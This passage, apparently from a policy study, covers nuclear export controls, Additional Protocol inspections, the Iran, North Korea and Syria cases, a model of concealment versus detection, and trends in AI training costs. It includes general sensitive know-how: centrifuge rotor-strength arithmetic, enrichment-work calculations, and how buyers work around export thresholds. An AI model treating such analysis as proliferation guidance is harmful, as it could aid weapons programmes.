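After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found another gap in export controls: Iraq had bought materials and machine tools to make centrifuges itself. The Nuclear Suppliers Group responded with a separate list of dual-use items, which the United Nations library catalogues as the IAEA's *Guidelines for transfers on nuclear-related dual-use equipment, material and related technology* (1992). That year the group also made trigger list exports conditional on safeguards covering all of the buyer's nuclear material, as the Soviet Union and its allies had urged in 1978.

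The changes in the rules for rotors show how far control had moved from the finished machine:

| Year | What the lists covered | Who else bought the same goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Equipment for separating uranium isotopes | Almost nobody |
| 1978 | Complete centrifuge assemblies | Almost nobody |
| 1984 | Rotor tubes, bellows, baffles and end caps made for centrifuges | Very few |
| 1992 | Strong steel and aluminium, carbon fibre, and machines that shape or balance rotors | Makers of aircraft, rockets and sports equipment |

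Each change brought more innocent purchases under export control. The dual-use list, for example, covers aluminium tubes wider than 75 mm if the alloy is strong enough for a centrifuge rotor. In 2001 Iraq ordered tens of thousands of such tubes. Most American intelligence agencies concluded that they were for centrifuges, and the US government used that conclusion to argue for war. Inspectors who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets.

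Dual-use items are also harder to supervise after the sale. A workshop with a new lathe has no uranium for inspectors to measure, as an enrichment plant does, so a licensing officer has to judge in advance whether the buyer is honest. Officers have to find the few dangerous orders among many ordinary ones. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires licences for items on a "Nuclear Referral List" drawn mostly from the group's dual-use list. By 2019 the international list also covered software, as the title of the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019) indicates.

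### The 2011 conditions for selling enrichment technology

Longer control lists did not settle which countries should be allowed to buy an enrichment plant. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse enrichment technology to any country that did not already have a full-scale working plant. Other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group objected to a permanent division between countries with the technology and countries without it. In 2011 the group agreed instead on conditions for supplying it.

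The text, which the Turkish research centre EDAM (2012) reproduces, limits such sales to countries with comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol, the agreement that gives inspectors wider access. But "pending" a protocol, a buyer may instead apply "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA", including a regional arrangement approved by the agency's board. This suited Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's plants and have refused the protocol.

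The Nuclear Suppliers Group had 48 members in 2026 but no power to punish them. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) notes that the group's guidelines are not binding. In 2008, at the request of the United States, the members exempted India from the requirement for safeguards on all nuclear material. The United States expected reactor sales in return, but no American company had sold India a reactor by September 2026.

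### Buying below the threshold or making parts at home

A buyer who reads a published list can see which goods do not need a licence. A formula from Wood and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much performance a buyer loses by choosing a weaker, unlisted metal. The highest speed that a rotor's wall can reach is about

v = √(σ / ρ),

where σ is the strength of the material and ρ is its density. In practice, a centrifuge's output rises roughly with the square of its speed, so it is roughly proportional to the strength of the metal.

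If a buyer settles for steel 10% weaker than the listed grade, each machine does about 10% less work, and the plant needs about 11% more machines. If the metal is a third weaker, the plant needs about 50% more. The estimate ignores safety margins and the extra pipes, bearings and motors. Still, the threshold makes a plant larger but doesn't prevent a buyer from building one. A government that wants a few bombs can tolerate that inefficiency more easily than a company that has to sell fuel at a profit.

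A country can also change the design to suit what it can make. Iran told inspectors in 2004 that a contractor working on the P-2 centrifuge had chosen a shorter carbon-fibre rotor in the belief that Iranian industry could not make the original steel rotor with bellows. Kemp's histories suggest that this option has long been available, since most of the countries he studied began with simple machines. The lists are therefore the biggest obstacle for a state that wants to build an advanced machine or copy someone else's design exactly.

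### Catch-all controls and Resolution 1540

A catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows or suspects it will be used for weapons. In many countries the government can also impose the requirement by warning the exporter. The United States and several European countries adopted such rules in the early 1990s, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group added one to its guidelines in 2004. The rule binds exporters only where national law includes it.

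A rule of this kind would have given the Dutch government the legal power it lacked in the 1970s to stop the export of the rotor tubes to Pakistan. It would probably have done less in Malaysia, where the workers at SCOPE did not know what they were making. A catch-all control works when somebody already has suspicions. An exporter who suspects nothing will not apply for a licence, and one who would rather not know has little reason to ask questions.

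The Khan network had also used countries outside the suppliers' agreements. In April 2004, two months after Khan's confession, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every member state to outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by private parties and to maintain effective export and border controls. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution is legally binding, unlike the suppliers' guidelines. But it sets no automatic penalty for noncompliance, and each government decides what counts as an effective control.

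Governments have complied with the reporting requirement much more fully than with the resolution's other requirements. Nearly all have sent the Council's committee at least one report, but a report on legislation is poor evidence of enforcement at ports. Two countries that the Khan network had used passed new export control laws, the United Arab Emirates in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. Progress elsewhere was slower. In 2026, 22 years after the resolution was adopted, an American government assessment quoted by the Arms Control Association found that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". Wood and colleagues expected lack of money to be a particular obstacle in poor countries, but it can't be the whole explanation in Saudi Arabia.

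### The Proliferation Security Initiative

Export controls fail if an exporter lies or a government does not check, so some states also try to stop cargoes in transit. In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen but had to let it continue because no law allowed anyone to keep the cargo. The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003. Participants promise to search suspicious ships and aircraft and to share intelligence, but only within their existing legal powers.

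The Proliferation Security Initiative is a political commitment with no treaty, secretariat or budget. More than 100 states have endorsed it, but China and India have not. The United States has also signed agreements with countries such as Panama and Liberia, where many shipping companies register their vessels, to speed up permission to board them. These agreements are binding, but using them still requires knowing which ship to stop.

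Participants in the Proliferation Security Initiative publish little about their operations, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate. American officials often cited the seizure from the BBC China as the initiative's great success, but John Wolf, who had headed the State Department's non-proliferation bureau, later said it was a separate operation. Germany also arranged for the metal tubes bound for North Korea to be stopped in April 2003, a month before the initiative began. Governments could evidently intercept cargoes without the initiative when they had good intelligence and the cooperation of the shipping company or a port. The initiative may have made that cooperation quicker and more routine, but the public record doesn't show how often.

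### How much the controls achieved

A list of refused export licences would be the most direct evidence of whether export controls work. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell one another about refusals so that a second supplier does not unknowingly approve the same sale, but they keep these notices confidential. Even a complete list would be inconclusive, because a refused buyer may find another supplier and a deterred buyer never applies.

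The history of the Khan network is mixed evidence on whether export controls work. A shortage of the right steel kept a South African firm from making rotors for Libya, but Pakistan completed its plant and Libya received large shipments. Companies in Germany, Switzerland and South Africa supplied the network while those countries belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so joining a control agreement did not ensure that a government would enforce it. Other suppliers were in countries outside the group, including Malaysia and Pakistan itself.

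The record suggests that export controls had a modest effect. They made some components hard to get, raised prices and gave investigators purchase orders to trace. They did not stop patient governments that had money and a willing middleman. Nobody can say how many years the controls added to these programmes, because poor management, political interruptions and difficult designs also delayed them.

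### Fuel guarantees, fuel banks and Angarsk

A country that depends on foreign nuclear fuel may want its own enrichment plant in case a supplier cuts it off for political reasons. Exporters have tried to remove this motive by guaranteeing supply. They can also point out that most countries would pay less for enrichment on the world market than at home.

Buying enrichment abroad saves too little to persuade a worried government to forgo its own plant. Wood and colleagues calculate that even if home enrichment cost three times the market price, nuclear electricity would cost less than 10% more. A government can reasonably regard that extra cost as an insurance premium. The market's record of reliable supply is only partly reassuring, because suppliers have mostly sold to friendly countries. Countries that trust their suppliers see little need for a new guarantee.

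Russia made the most concrete offer. In 2005 it proposed that Iran share ownership of an enrichment plant on Russian soil. When that failed, it set up the International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk in Siberia and invited other countries to buy a stake. Members would receive enrichment services but no access to the technology, and only countries with no plans for sensitive nuclear technology of their own could join. Loukianova (2008), in *The Angarsk IUEC Wants You!*, reported that Armenia and Kazakhstan had joined and promised not to develop enrichment at home, and that Ukraine had apparently agreed to take part.

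Russia had approached many other countries, including Japan, South Korea and Finland. Even Armenia's membership came with a uranium mining venture, help with the safety of its existing nuclear power station and an offer to build a new one. Loukianova asked whether the centre mattered if Iran and similar countries stayed out. Her doubt is well founded, because fuel offers mainly attract countries that want fuel. A share in a Russian company gives a government neither the option of a bomb nor the prestige that Wood and colleagues say centrifuges had acquired in the Middle East.

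Fuel banks offer a reserve for emergencies. Russia agreed in 2010 to keep 120 tonnes of low enriched uranium at Angarsk for countries whose supply fails for political reasons. The IAEA's own bank in Kazakhstan received its uranium in 2019 and holds about 90 tonnes, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. Countries can use the IAEA's bank without giving up enrichment. Many governments would have opposed such a condition as an attack on their treaty rights, but without it the bank can only reduce one motive for building an enrichment plant.

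The United States has asked for more in its own agreements. A country must sign a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, before it can buy American reactors or nuclear fuel. Under what officials call the "gold standard", the country also gives up enrichment and the separation of plutonium. Only two of the 26 agreements in force, those with Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, meet this standard, according to *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026). The Emirates accepted it in 2009 but kept the right to reopen the agreement if the United States gave a neighbour better terms.

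### The American agreement with Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia refused the gold standard through more than a decade of talks, and in July 2026 the United States signed an agreement without it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation", but mentions neither enrichment nor the Additional Protocol. The agreement itself opens a path to enrichment and does not require the Additional Protocol. Saudi leaders have said they would build a bomb if Iran did.

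Once the agreement is in force, the two governments will spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes sense, and they must then agree in writing before any enrichment begins. A plant that used American technology could enrich to 5%, or up to 20% after a further study. By the rough count of atoms used earlier, uranium at 20% has lost about 97% of its unwanted uranium-238. According to press reports, Americans might run the plant as a "black box" that Saudi staff could not examine. The Arms Control Association warns that information could still leak and that Saudi Arabia could seize the plant if relations broke down.

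The agreement does not oblige the United States to supply enrichment technology, and Menton finds it hard to imagine a study that favours a Saudi plant in the near future. Chris Wright, the American energy secretary, has made the same point, since the kingdom has no power reactors yet. But *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a newspaper report that, if a study does not favour a plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years. Two confidential letters may contain the details.

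The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a special safeguards agreement in place of the Additional Protocol. It lets the IAEA inspect sites where the two countries cooperate, with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already there. The Arms Control Association concludes from the text that inspectors would have no right to visit undeclared sites elsewhere, and that the agreement would not cover purely Saudi uranium mining. It would therefore help inspectors detect misuse of an American plant but do little to help them find a secret Saudi one.

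Transferring enrichment technology on these terms would be hard to reconcile with the 2011 conditions, which the United States had pushed for. American officials might invoke the alternative for countries without a protocol, because the special agreement needs the IAEA board's approval. But that alternative applies while a protocol is "pending", and Saudi Arabia has not agreed to adopt one. The administration's public assessment does not address the conflict.

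Supporters of the agreement argue that China or Russia would otherwise take the business and ask for fewer assurances. That is plausible for reactors but less convincing for enrichment, because neither country has supplied it to Saudi Arabia and Russia's nuclear company makes money by selling fuel for the reactors it builds. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology under an agreement of this kind. It has kept to that practice so far, but it has dropped its demand for a protocol before learning whether the study will favour a plant.

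Congress can block the agreement only with enough votes to override a presidential veto. On 3 December 2026, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicted that it would enter into force later that month, although President Trump had said that it also depended on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel. If the study starts then, the decision on enrichment will come no earlier than the end of 2028. Even before that decision, the Emirates can ask to reopen their own agreement, South Korea is negotiating with Washington over enrichment, and Iran has a new reason to reject stricter inspections than Saudi Arabia has accepted.

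## Inspections under the Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol, which Saudi Arabia has still not adopted, grew out of a failure of inspections in Iraq. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme, using centrifuges and an older method that separates isotopes in a magnetic field. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre the inspectors visited, but in buildings they did not usually check.

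### Programme 93+2

Before the Additional Protocol, the IAEA could look beyond declared sites by asking for a "special inspection" if it suspected that a state's declaration was incomplete. It asked for one in North Korea in 1993, after samples did not match the country's account of the plutonium it had separated. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Asking for a special inspection amounts to an accusation, so the IAEA could hardly use such inspections for routine checks.

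In 1993 the IAEA also began a reform called Programme 93+2, named for its starting year and the two years it was supposed to take. Inspectors could adopt some measures at once, such as taking dust samples in plants they already visited, but others needed new legal authority. IAEA records show that by June 1996 the agency's Board of Governors had agreed that more information, environmental sampling and wider physical access would help inspectors detect undeclared nuclear work.

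Countries with large nuclear industries, including Germany, Japan and Canada, resisted the stronger drafts because the new duties would not bind the United States. President Bill Clinton ended the deadlock by promising to apply the measures at home as far as possible. An earlier American offer to accept safeguards had helped persuade Germany and Japan to join the treaty itself, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an analysis of the American protocol. The Board approved the model text, INFCIRC/540, in May 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq.

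### How the protocol works

A state that signs a protocol in addition to a full safeguards agreement must accept every measure in the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, so it cannot agree to the reporting requirements but refuse inspectors' visits.

The reporting goes well beyond nuclear material. A state must declare its uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, any workshop that makes centrifuge rotor tubes or assembles centrifuges, and research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if the research uses no uranium. Engineers can spend years spinning empty rotors before they need any uranium, and under the older rules a state could do all of that without reporting it. The US Congressional Research Service (2017) notes that states must also report their plans for the next ten years and their trade in listed items for enrichment, reprocessing and reactors. The IAEA can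 then compare an exporter's report with what the buyer has declared.

Inspectors can follow up with short-notice visits, which the protocol calls complementary access. They must give at least 24 hours' notice for an undeclared site and two hours for certain inspections at declared ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. At a location the state has not declared, inspectors start with environmental samples and may go further only if the results do not resolve the question. A state that says it cannot let them in must make "every reasonable effort" to meet their needs nearby or by other means. The state can also cover equipment or restrict the inspectors' route to protect industrial secrets.

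Inspectors take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with a cloth, which they send to a laboratory. Handling uranium leaves microscopic particles that are very hard to clean away, and the laboratory can measure the share of uranium-235 in a single particle. A particle of highly enriched uranium in a plant declared to make only reactor fuel needs an explanation. The method works inside or close to a building. The protocol also provides for sampling over wide areas, but only once the Board has approved the procedure.

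None of these measures would have much effect alone:

| Measure | What it adds | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wider declarations | A fuller account of research, workshops and mines | A state that hides a plant can also leave out its workshops |
| Export reports | Information from somebody other than the inspected state | They miss home-made parts, unlisted goods and smuggling |
| Complementary access | A chance to check a suspicion on the spot | Inspectors have to know where to go |
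| Environmental sampling | Physical evidence of past work | Somebody has to get inside or very near the building |

Inspectors are much more likely to find a hidden plant if they have information about where to look. Suppose that a country has hidden a small centrifuge plant in one of 1,000 suitable buildings and that inspectors can visit 20 a year. If they choose at random, their chance of finding it in a given year is 2%. If declarations, export reports and satellite images narrow the list to 50 buildings, the chance rises to 40%. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that a visit always exposes the plant, but no realistic number of inspectors could make up for a lack of leads.

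After comparing this evidence, the IAEA may draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. For a state without a protocol, it can draw a conclusion only about declared material. The broader conclusion means that inspectors have looked for undeclared work and found no sign of it, but it does not prove that none exists.

### States without a protocol

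At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the safeguards agreement, and four had neither.

Many of the 47 have little nuclear activity, but a few matter a great deal. Argentina and Brazil both have enrichment plants. Egypt and Saudi Arabia plan to use nuclear power, and both are rivals of Iran. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows that Algeria signed in 2018 but had not brought its protocol into force. Iran signed in 2003 but never ratified.

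A refusal to sign is weak evidence of a secret programme. Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil accepts voluntary extra inspections but objects on principle to making them the standard for everyone. South Africa, which gave up its own nuclear weapons, wants every state to adopt the protocol. But a government with something to hide has the strongest reason to stay out, so the IAEA is likely to have the least access in the states it most needs to inspect.

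### Iran from 2003 to June 2025

Inspectors have worked in Iran with the protocol, without it and, lately, with hardly any access at all.

| Period | What inspectors could check | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003 to February 2006 | Declared material, plus the protocol on a voluntary basis | The Board reported Iran to the Security Council |
| February 2006 to January 2016 | Declared material only | The 2015 nuclear deal took effect |
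| January 2016 to February 2021 | Declared material, the protocol and centrifuge workshops | Iran withdrew its consent after the United States left the deal |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | Mostly declared material | Israeli and American air strikes |

Samples that inspectors wiped from surfaces in Iran in 2003 exposed a false declaration. Iran had said that it built its centrifuges itself and had not enriched any uranium. It kept inspectors from taking samples at a workshop in Tehran for months and refurbished the building in the meantime, but the samples still contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran then admitted buying parts from Khan's network and claimed that the particles had come with them. Inspectors needed Pakistan's cooperation to check this claim, and a later comparison with parts from Pakistan largely supported it.

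Iran applied the protocol from December 2003 until February 2006. It had not ratified the protocol, so it was free to stop. It later built an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders revealed that their intelligence services already knew of it. Ordinary inspections were unlikely to find the plant during construction, because it did not yet contain any uranium to audit.

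Under the 2015 deal, Iran limited its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions and applied the protocol again. Inspectors could also visit the workshops where Iran made and assembled centrifuges. From these visits they learned how many centrifuges existed, the figure they most need to judge whether some could be running in secret. President Trump announced the American withdrawal in May 2018. Iran began to leave the deal a year later and told the IAEA in February 2021 that it would stop applying the protocol, according to a timeline by the American broadcaster KVIA.

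Access was difficult even while the protocol applied. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared locations where it suspected past nuclear work. Iran didn't let inspectors in until late that summer, and they found traces of processed uranium at both places. The IAEA never got satisfactory explanations for these and other finds, and on 12 June 2025 its Board declared that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement.

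That same day Iran told the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Most states must report a nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it. In 2021 Iran went back to an older rule, which let a state wait to report a facility until 180 days before uranium arrived there. The IAEA does not accept that Iran had the right to do this. Inspectors planned to visit Isfahan on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning.

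### What inspectors can verify in Iran now

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025. In September it agreed with Iran on procedures for their return, and the IAEA (2025) reported in November that it had inspected many of the facilities that the strikes had not damaged. On 20 November the IAEA's Board asked for a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the agreement the same day. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station, in June and again in September.

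Inspectors have therefore lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,875 kg of it when the first strikes began, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material. But by June 2026 the agency could give no information on the stockpile's size, composition or location, and could not confirm that enrichment had stopped. It also did not know how many centrifuges Iran had, because it had lost access to the centrifuge workshops in 2021.

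By the IAEA's measure of 25 kg of uranium-235 per bomb, the 60% material would be enough for about ten bombs. Very little of the enrichment work remains. Engineers calculate that work with a "value function",

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)),

where x is the share of uranium-235. The work equals the value of the product plus the value of the waste, minus the value of the starting material, each multiplied by its mass. Making 1 kg of 90% uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units of work if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. Making it from 60% uranium takes about 2.2 units if the waste contains 20%. Iran had thus done roughly 99% of the work. A hidden plant that needed a year to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium could finish the same amount from this stock in less than a week, not counting the time to set up and fill the machines.

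The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, and much of the uranium enriched to 60% may lie under rubble. Nobody outside Iran can confirm where the stock is or what condition it is in. Satellite images showed regular traffic in early February 2026 at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of the material. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) complained that the June report contained much less detail on possible storage sites than IAEA head Rafael Grossi had given in interviews. The IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), which describes a confidential report of 13 November.

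If inspectors return, they will have to rebuild their accounts from whatever they find. A shortfall of 20 kg might mean that the bombs had scattered the material or that Iran had moved it, and it could be impossible to tell which. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on uranium of this kind, and by November 2026 inspectors had missed 17 of them.

Iran argues that it cannot admit inspectors while the United States threatens to bomb the places they would visit. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and has stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. Iran's ambassador told the Board that holding Iran responsible would be blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued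 military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the state broadcaster. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". In September the same four governments had said that no technical or safety reason kept inspectors away.

Iran's concern about the strikes is reasonable, since a list of buildings that helps inspectors could also help an attacker choose targets. But the strikes cannot explain why Iran stopped applying the protocol four years earlier or why it had left the IAEA's questions about old sites unanswered. The same concern weakens inspections in general, because a state will reveal less if it expects others to use the information against it.

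### North Korea and Syria

North Korea expelled its last IAEA inspectors in 2009, so the agency monitors the country through satellite images and published material. On 9 June 2025, Grossi told the Board about a suspicious new building at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex. Lewis and Lair (2025), in *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?*, matched his description to a site they had been following. The building had a central hall about 95 metres long and 24 metres wide, surrounded by offices, and resembled an enrichment plant at Kangson, near the capital.

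By September 2026 the IAEA had concluded that the new building at Yongbyon was an enrichment plant with room for up to 28 cascades, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). Within weeks, analysts also saw an extension to the older plant there. *North Korea expanding uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon* (Zwirko, 2026) used commercial images to date the start of construction to mid-September. The outside was complete by late October, according to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

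This was faster than the detection of most earlier centrifuge programmes, but the analysts had unusual advantages. They were watching a known nuclear site, they had Kangson as a model, and North Korea published photographs from inside its plants. A satellite image from 2002 shows Kangson under construction, but outside researchers did not publicly identify it until 2018, though governments may have known earlier. Heat would not have revealed the new hall, since a centrifuge plant of that size would use only about 365 kilowatts. A picture of a roof also cannot show how many centrifuges are running or how far they enrich uranium.

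Syria's secret project was a reactor for making plutonium. Israel bombed the building near Deir ez-Zor in 2007. Inspectors visited once, in 2008, and found traces of processed uranium, but Syria then refused to let them return. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, and its Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

The rest of the evidence came out only after Syria's ruler, Bashar al-Assad, fell. Hürriyet Daily News' *Watchdog finds ‘tons’ of nuclear material in Syria* reports that on 17 July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about a store of nuclear material. Inspectors found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, including 55 tons in fuel rods, and confirmed that the cooling system at Deir ez-Zor was consistent with a reactor, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. The material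 is now under safeguards and the IAEA has closed its investigation, according to Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026).

The inspectors had therefore been right in 2011 about the reactor, based on images, one visit and a few particles, but they had missed the fuel for almost two decades. With the same waste assumption as before, 73 tons of natural uranium would be enough for about 12 bombs if a country had centrifuges and could turn the metal into gas. The case shows how much uranium a state can hide from anyone tracking the supply. Syria had no Additional Protocol, but one would have helped only if Assad had let inspectors use it.

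### Detection without enforcement

After the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, the Council passed six resolutions between 2006 and 2010, several of which imposed sanctions, but Iran kept enriching uranium. The sanctions probably helped produce the 2015 deal, which is the best example of pressure leading to better access for inspectors. The deal's main protections depended on consent from both Iran and the United States, and they lasted about five years.

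The Board's finding of June 2025 had even less diplomatic effect, because the bombing began the next day. IAEA rules require the Board to report such a finding to the Security Council. The Board put this off for more than a year to give Iran time, and in September 2026 the four Western governments proposed a resolution to make the report, as the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) records. The Security Council had restored its six old resolutions a year earlier. They order Iran to stop enriching uranium and require the IAEA to verify that it has, which the agency cannot do without access.

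Governments can also use force to enforce a finding. The strikes damaged much more of Iran's equipment than any resolution had, but they also ended the inspections that showed where the uranium was. Israel's strike in Syria did not end any inspections, because inspectors had no access to that reactor. A government considering bombing an inspected plant has to weigh the damage it can do against the loss of the information that inspections provide.

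### A model of the race between hiding and detection

New technology could help both states trying to hide a centrifuge programme and the inspectors looking for it. 3D printing might let a state make centrifuge parts without ordering them abroad, and AI models might supply expertise that its engineers lack. Better satellites and automated analysis of trade data could help inspectors. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, built a mathematical model of this competition, which they present as a way to organise the discussion, not as a forecast.

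The model gives each side a score. Hiding, P, starts at 20 and detection, D, at 50, because the authors believe that inspectors and intelligence agencies are now ahead. Hiding improves smoothly, since companies develop the underlying technology for other customers, and levels off at 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt)),

where t is the time in years and g is the rate of growth. Detection improves in jumps, because governments tend to act after a crisis, as they did after Iraq. In the basic version it gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. The chance that others detect a secret weapons programme is

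0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4(P − D))).

The chance of detection is close to 100% when detection is well ahead of hiding, and never falls below 10%. (One formula in the article has the opposite sign, which would make detection easier as hiding improved, but the published results match the version above.) In the model, states attempt a secret breakout at a rate of one every 20 years. In some runs, the rate rises as much as fourfold when hiding is far ahead, because more states are tempted to try.

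Allison and Herzog then compare three rates of progress in concealment, each with and without a "moonshot", a programme of three large improvements in detection within six years. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years.

| Initial doubling time for hiding | Basic detection | With moonshot | More states tempted | More states tempted, with moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
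| 3 years | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The paper concludes that early spending on detection works well if methods of hiding improve slowly, but that it cannot keep up with very fast AI progress. If progress is that fast, the paper favors relying more on export controls, limits on access to AI model weights, and efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

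The result for fast progress follows almost directly from the chosen numbers. Hiding can reach 120 points, while detection reaches only 82 even with the moonshot, so hiding must exceed detection if it grows quickly enough. A higher ceiling for detection would change the conclusion. The 25-month doubling time comes from computer chips and the gap between two OpenAI models, and the seven-month doubling time comes from a trend in AI capabilities. Neither measures how well a state can hide a centrifuge plant, which still needs uranium, buildings and people who might talk. Montgomery, whose work on tacit knowledge explains some of Pakistan's troubles, expects states to struggle to put new technologies to use. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI spreads more easily because many people already know how to use it.

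The rate of attempts is uncertain too. The evidence for it includes a count of secret programmes exposed since 1991, which leaves out any that nobody has found. The model also includes only one chance of detection per attempt, although a real programme lasts for years. If the 10% minimum applied every year, others would have about a 52% chance of discovering a seven-year project, even when concealment was far ahead of detection.

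Allison and Herzog write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk under the fastest progress, but this does not fit the article's formula. When hiding is far ahead of detection, the change only lowers the chance of escaping detection from 90% to 85%, which cuts the risk by about 6%. Raising the minimum may still be good advice, since inspectors have often relied on defectors, stray particles and other evidence that a state failed to control, but the model gives little support for the size of the benefit they claim.

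## Measurements of falling AI training costs and of the lag behind the frontier

Centrifuges spread once a small bomb programme could afford a plant and fit it into an ordinary building. The corresponding change in AI is easier to measure, because many developers publish their models and outsiders can test them all on the same questions. By most central estimates, the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of between 2.5 and 10 each year. Open-weight models match the best closed ones after roughly four to seven months. Both figures are less certain than they appear, and falling compute requirements alone do not easily explain the short lag.

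### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. Money buys compute, at a rate that depends on the hardware, and compute produces performance, at a rate that depends on the algorithms. If i is the money spent, b the compute it buys and p the model's performance, then

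b = H(i) and p = A(b), so p = A(H(i)).

Training an AI system to a given level of performance gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. The chips used for AI doubled their computing power per dollar about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better image-recognition algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed score about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates would cut the cost of reaching a fixed score by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Actual prices fell at nearly the same rate. Training a program to correctly label 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of about 3.8 a year.

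Each improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more groups can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which also helps the biggest spenders. They therefore keep reaching new capabilities first, while older ones spread to everyone else.

Leaders can pull further ahead if they raise their spending faster than others or keep their best algorithms secret. But they can lose their advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one would be of little extra use. Leaders can also lose their advantage by publishing their models' weights.

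In their model, Pilz and colleagues assume that developers have enough training data and that compute is the main influence on performance. They also distinguish performance, such as accuracy in predicting the next word, from capabilities, such as writing a working program. A capability may appear abruptly even though performance improves smoothly, so a steady fall in costs could make a dangerous capability affordable to many groups with little warning.

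### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing old and new models that perform equally well and calculating how much less compute the new ones took to train. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and co-authors, did this by fitting a curve to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is a reduction by a factor of about 2.7 a year. However, the study judged models by how well they predict text, and its data predate models that reason at length before answering.

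Newer models are hard to compare with old ones because they soon score close to 100% on any single test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

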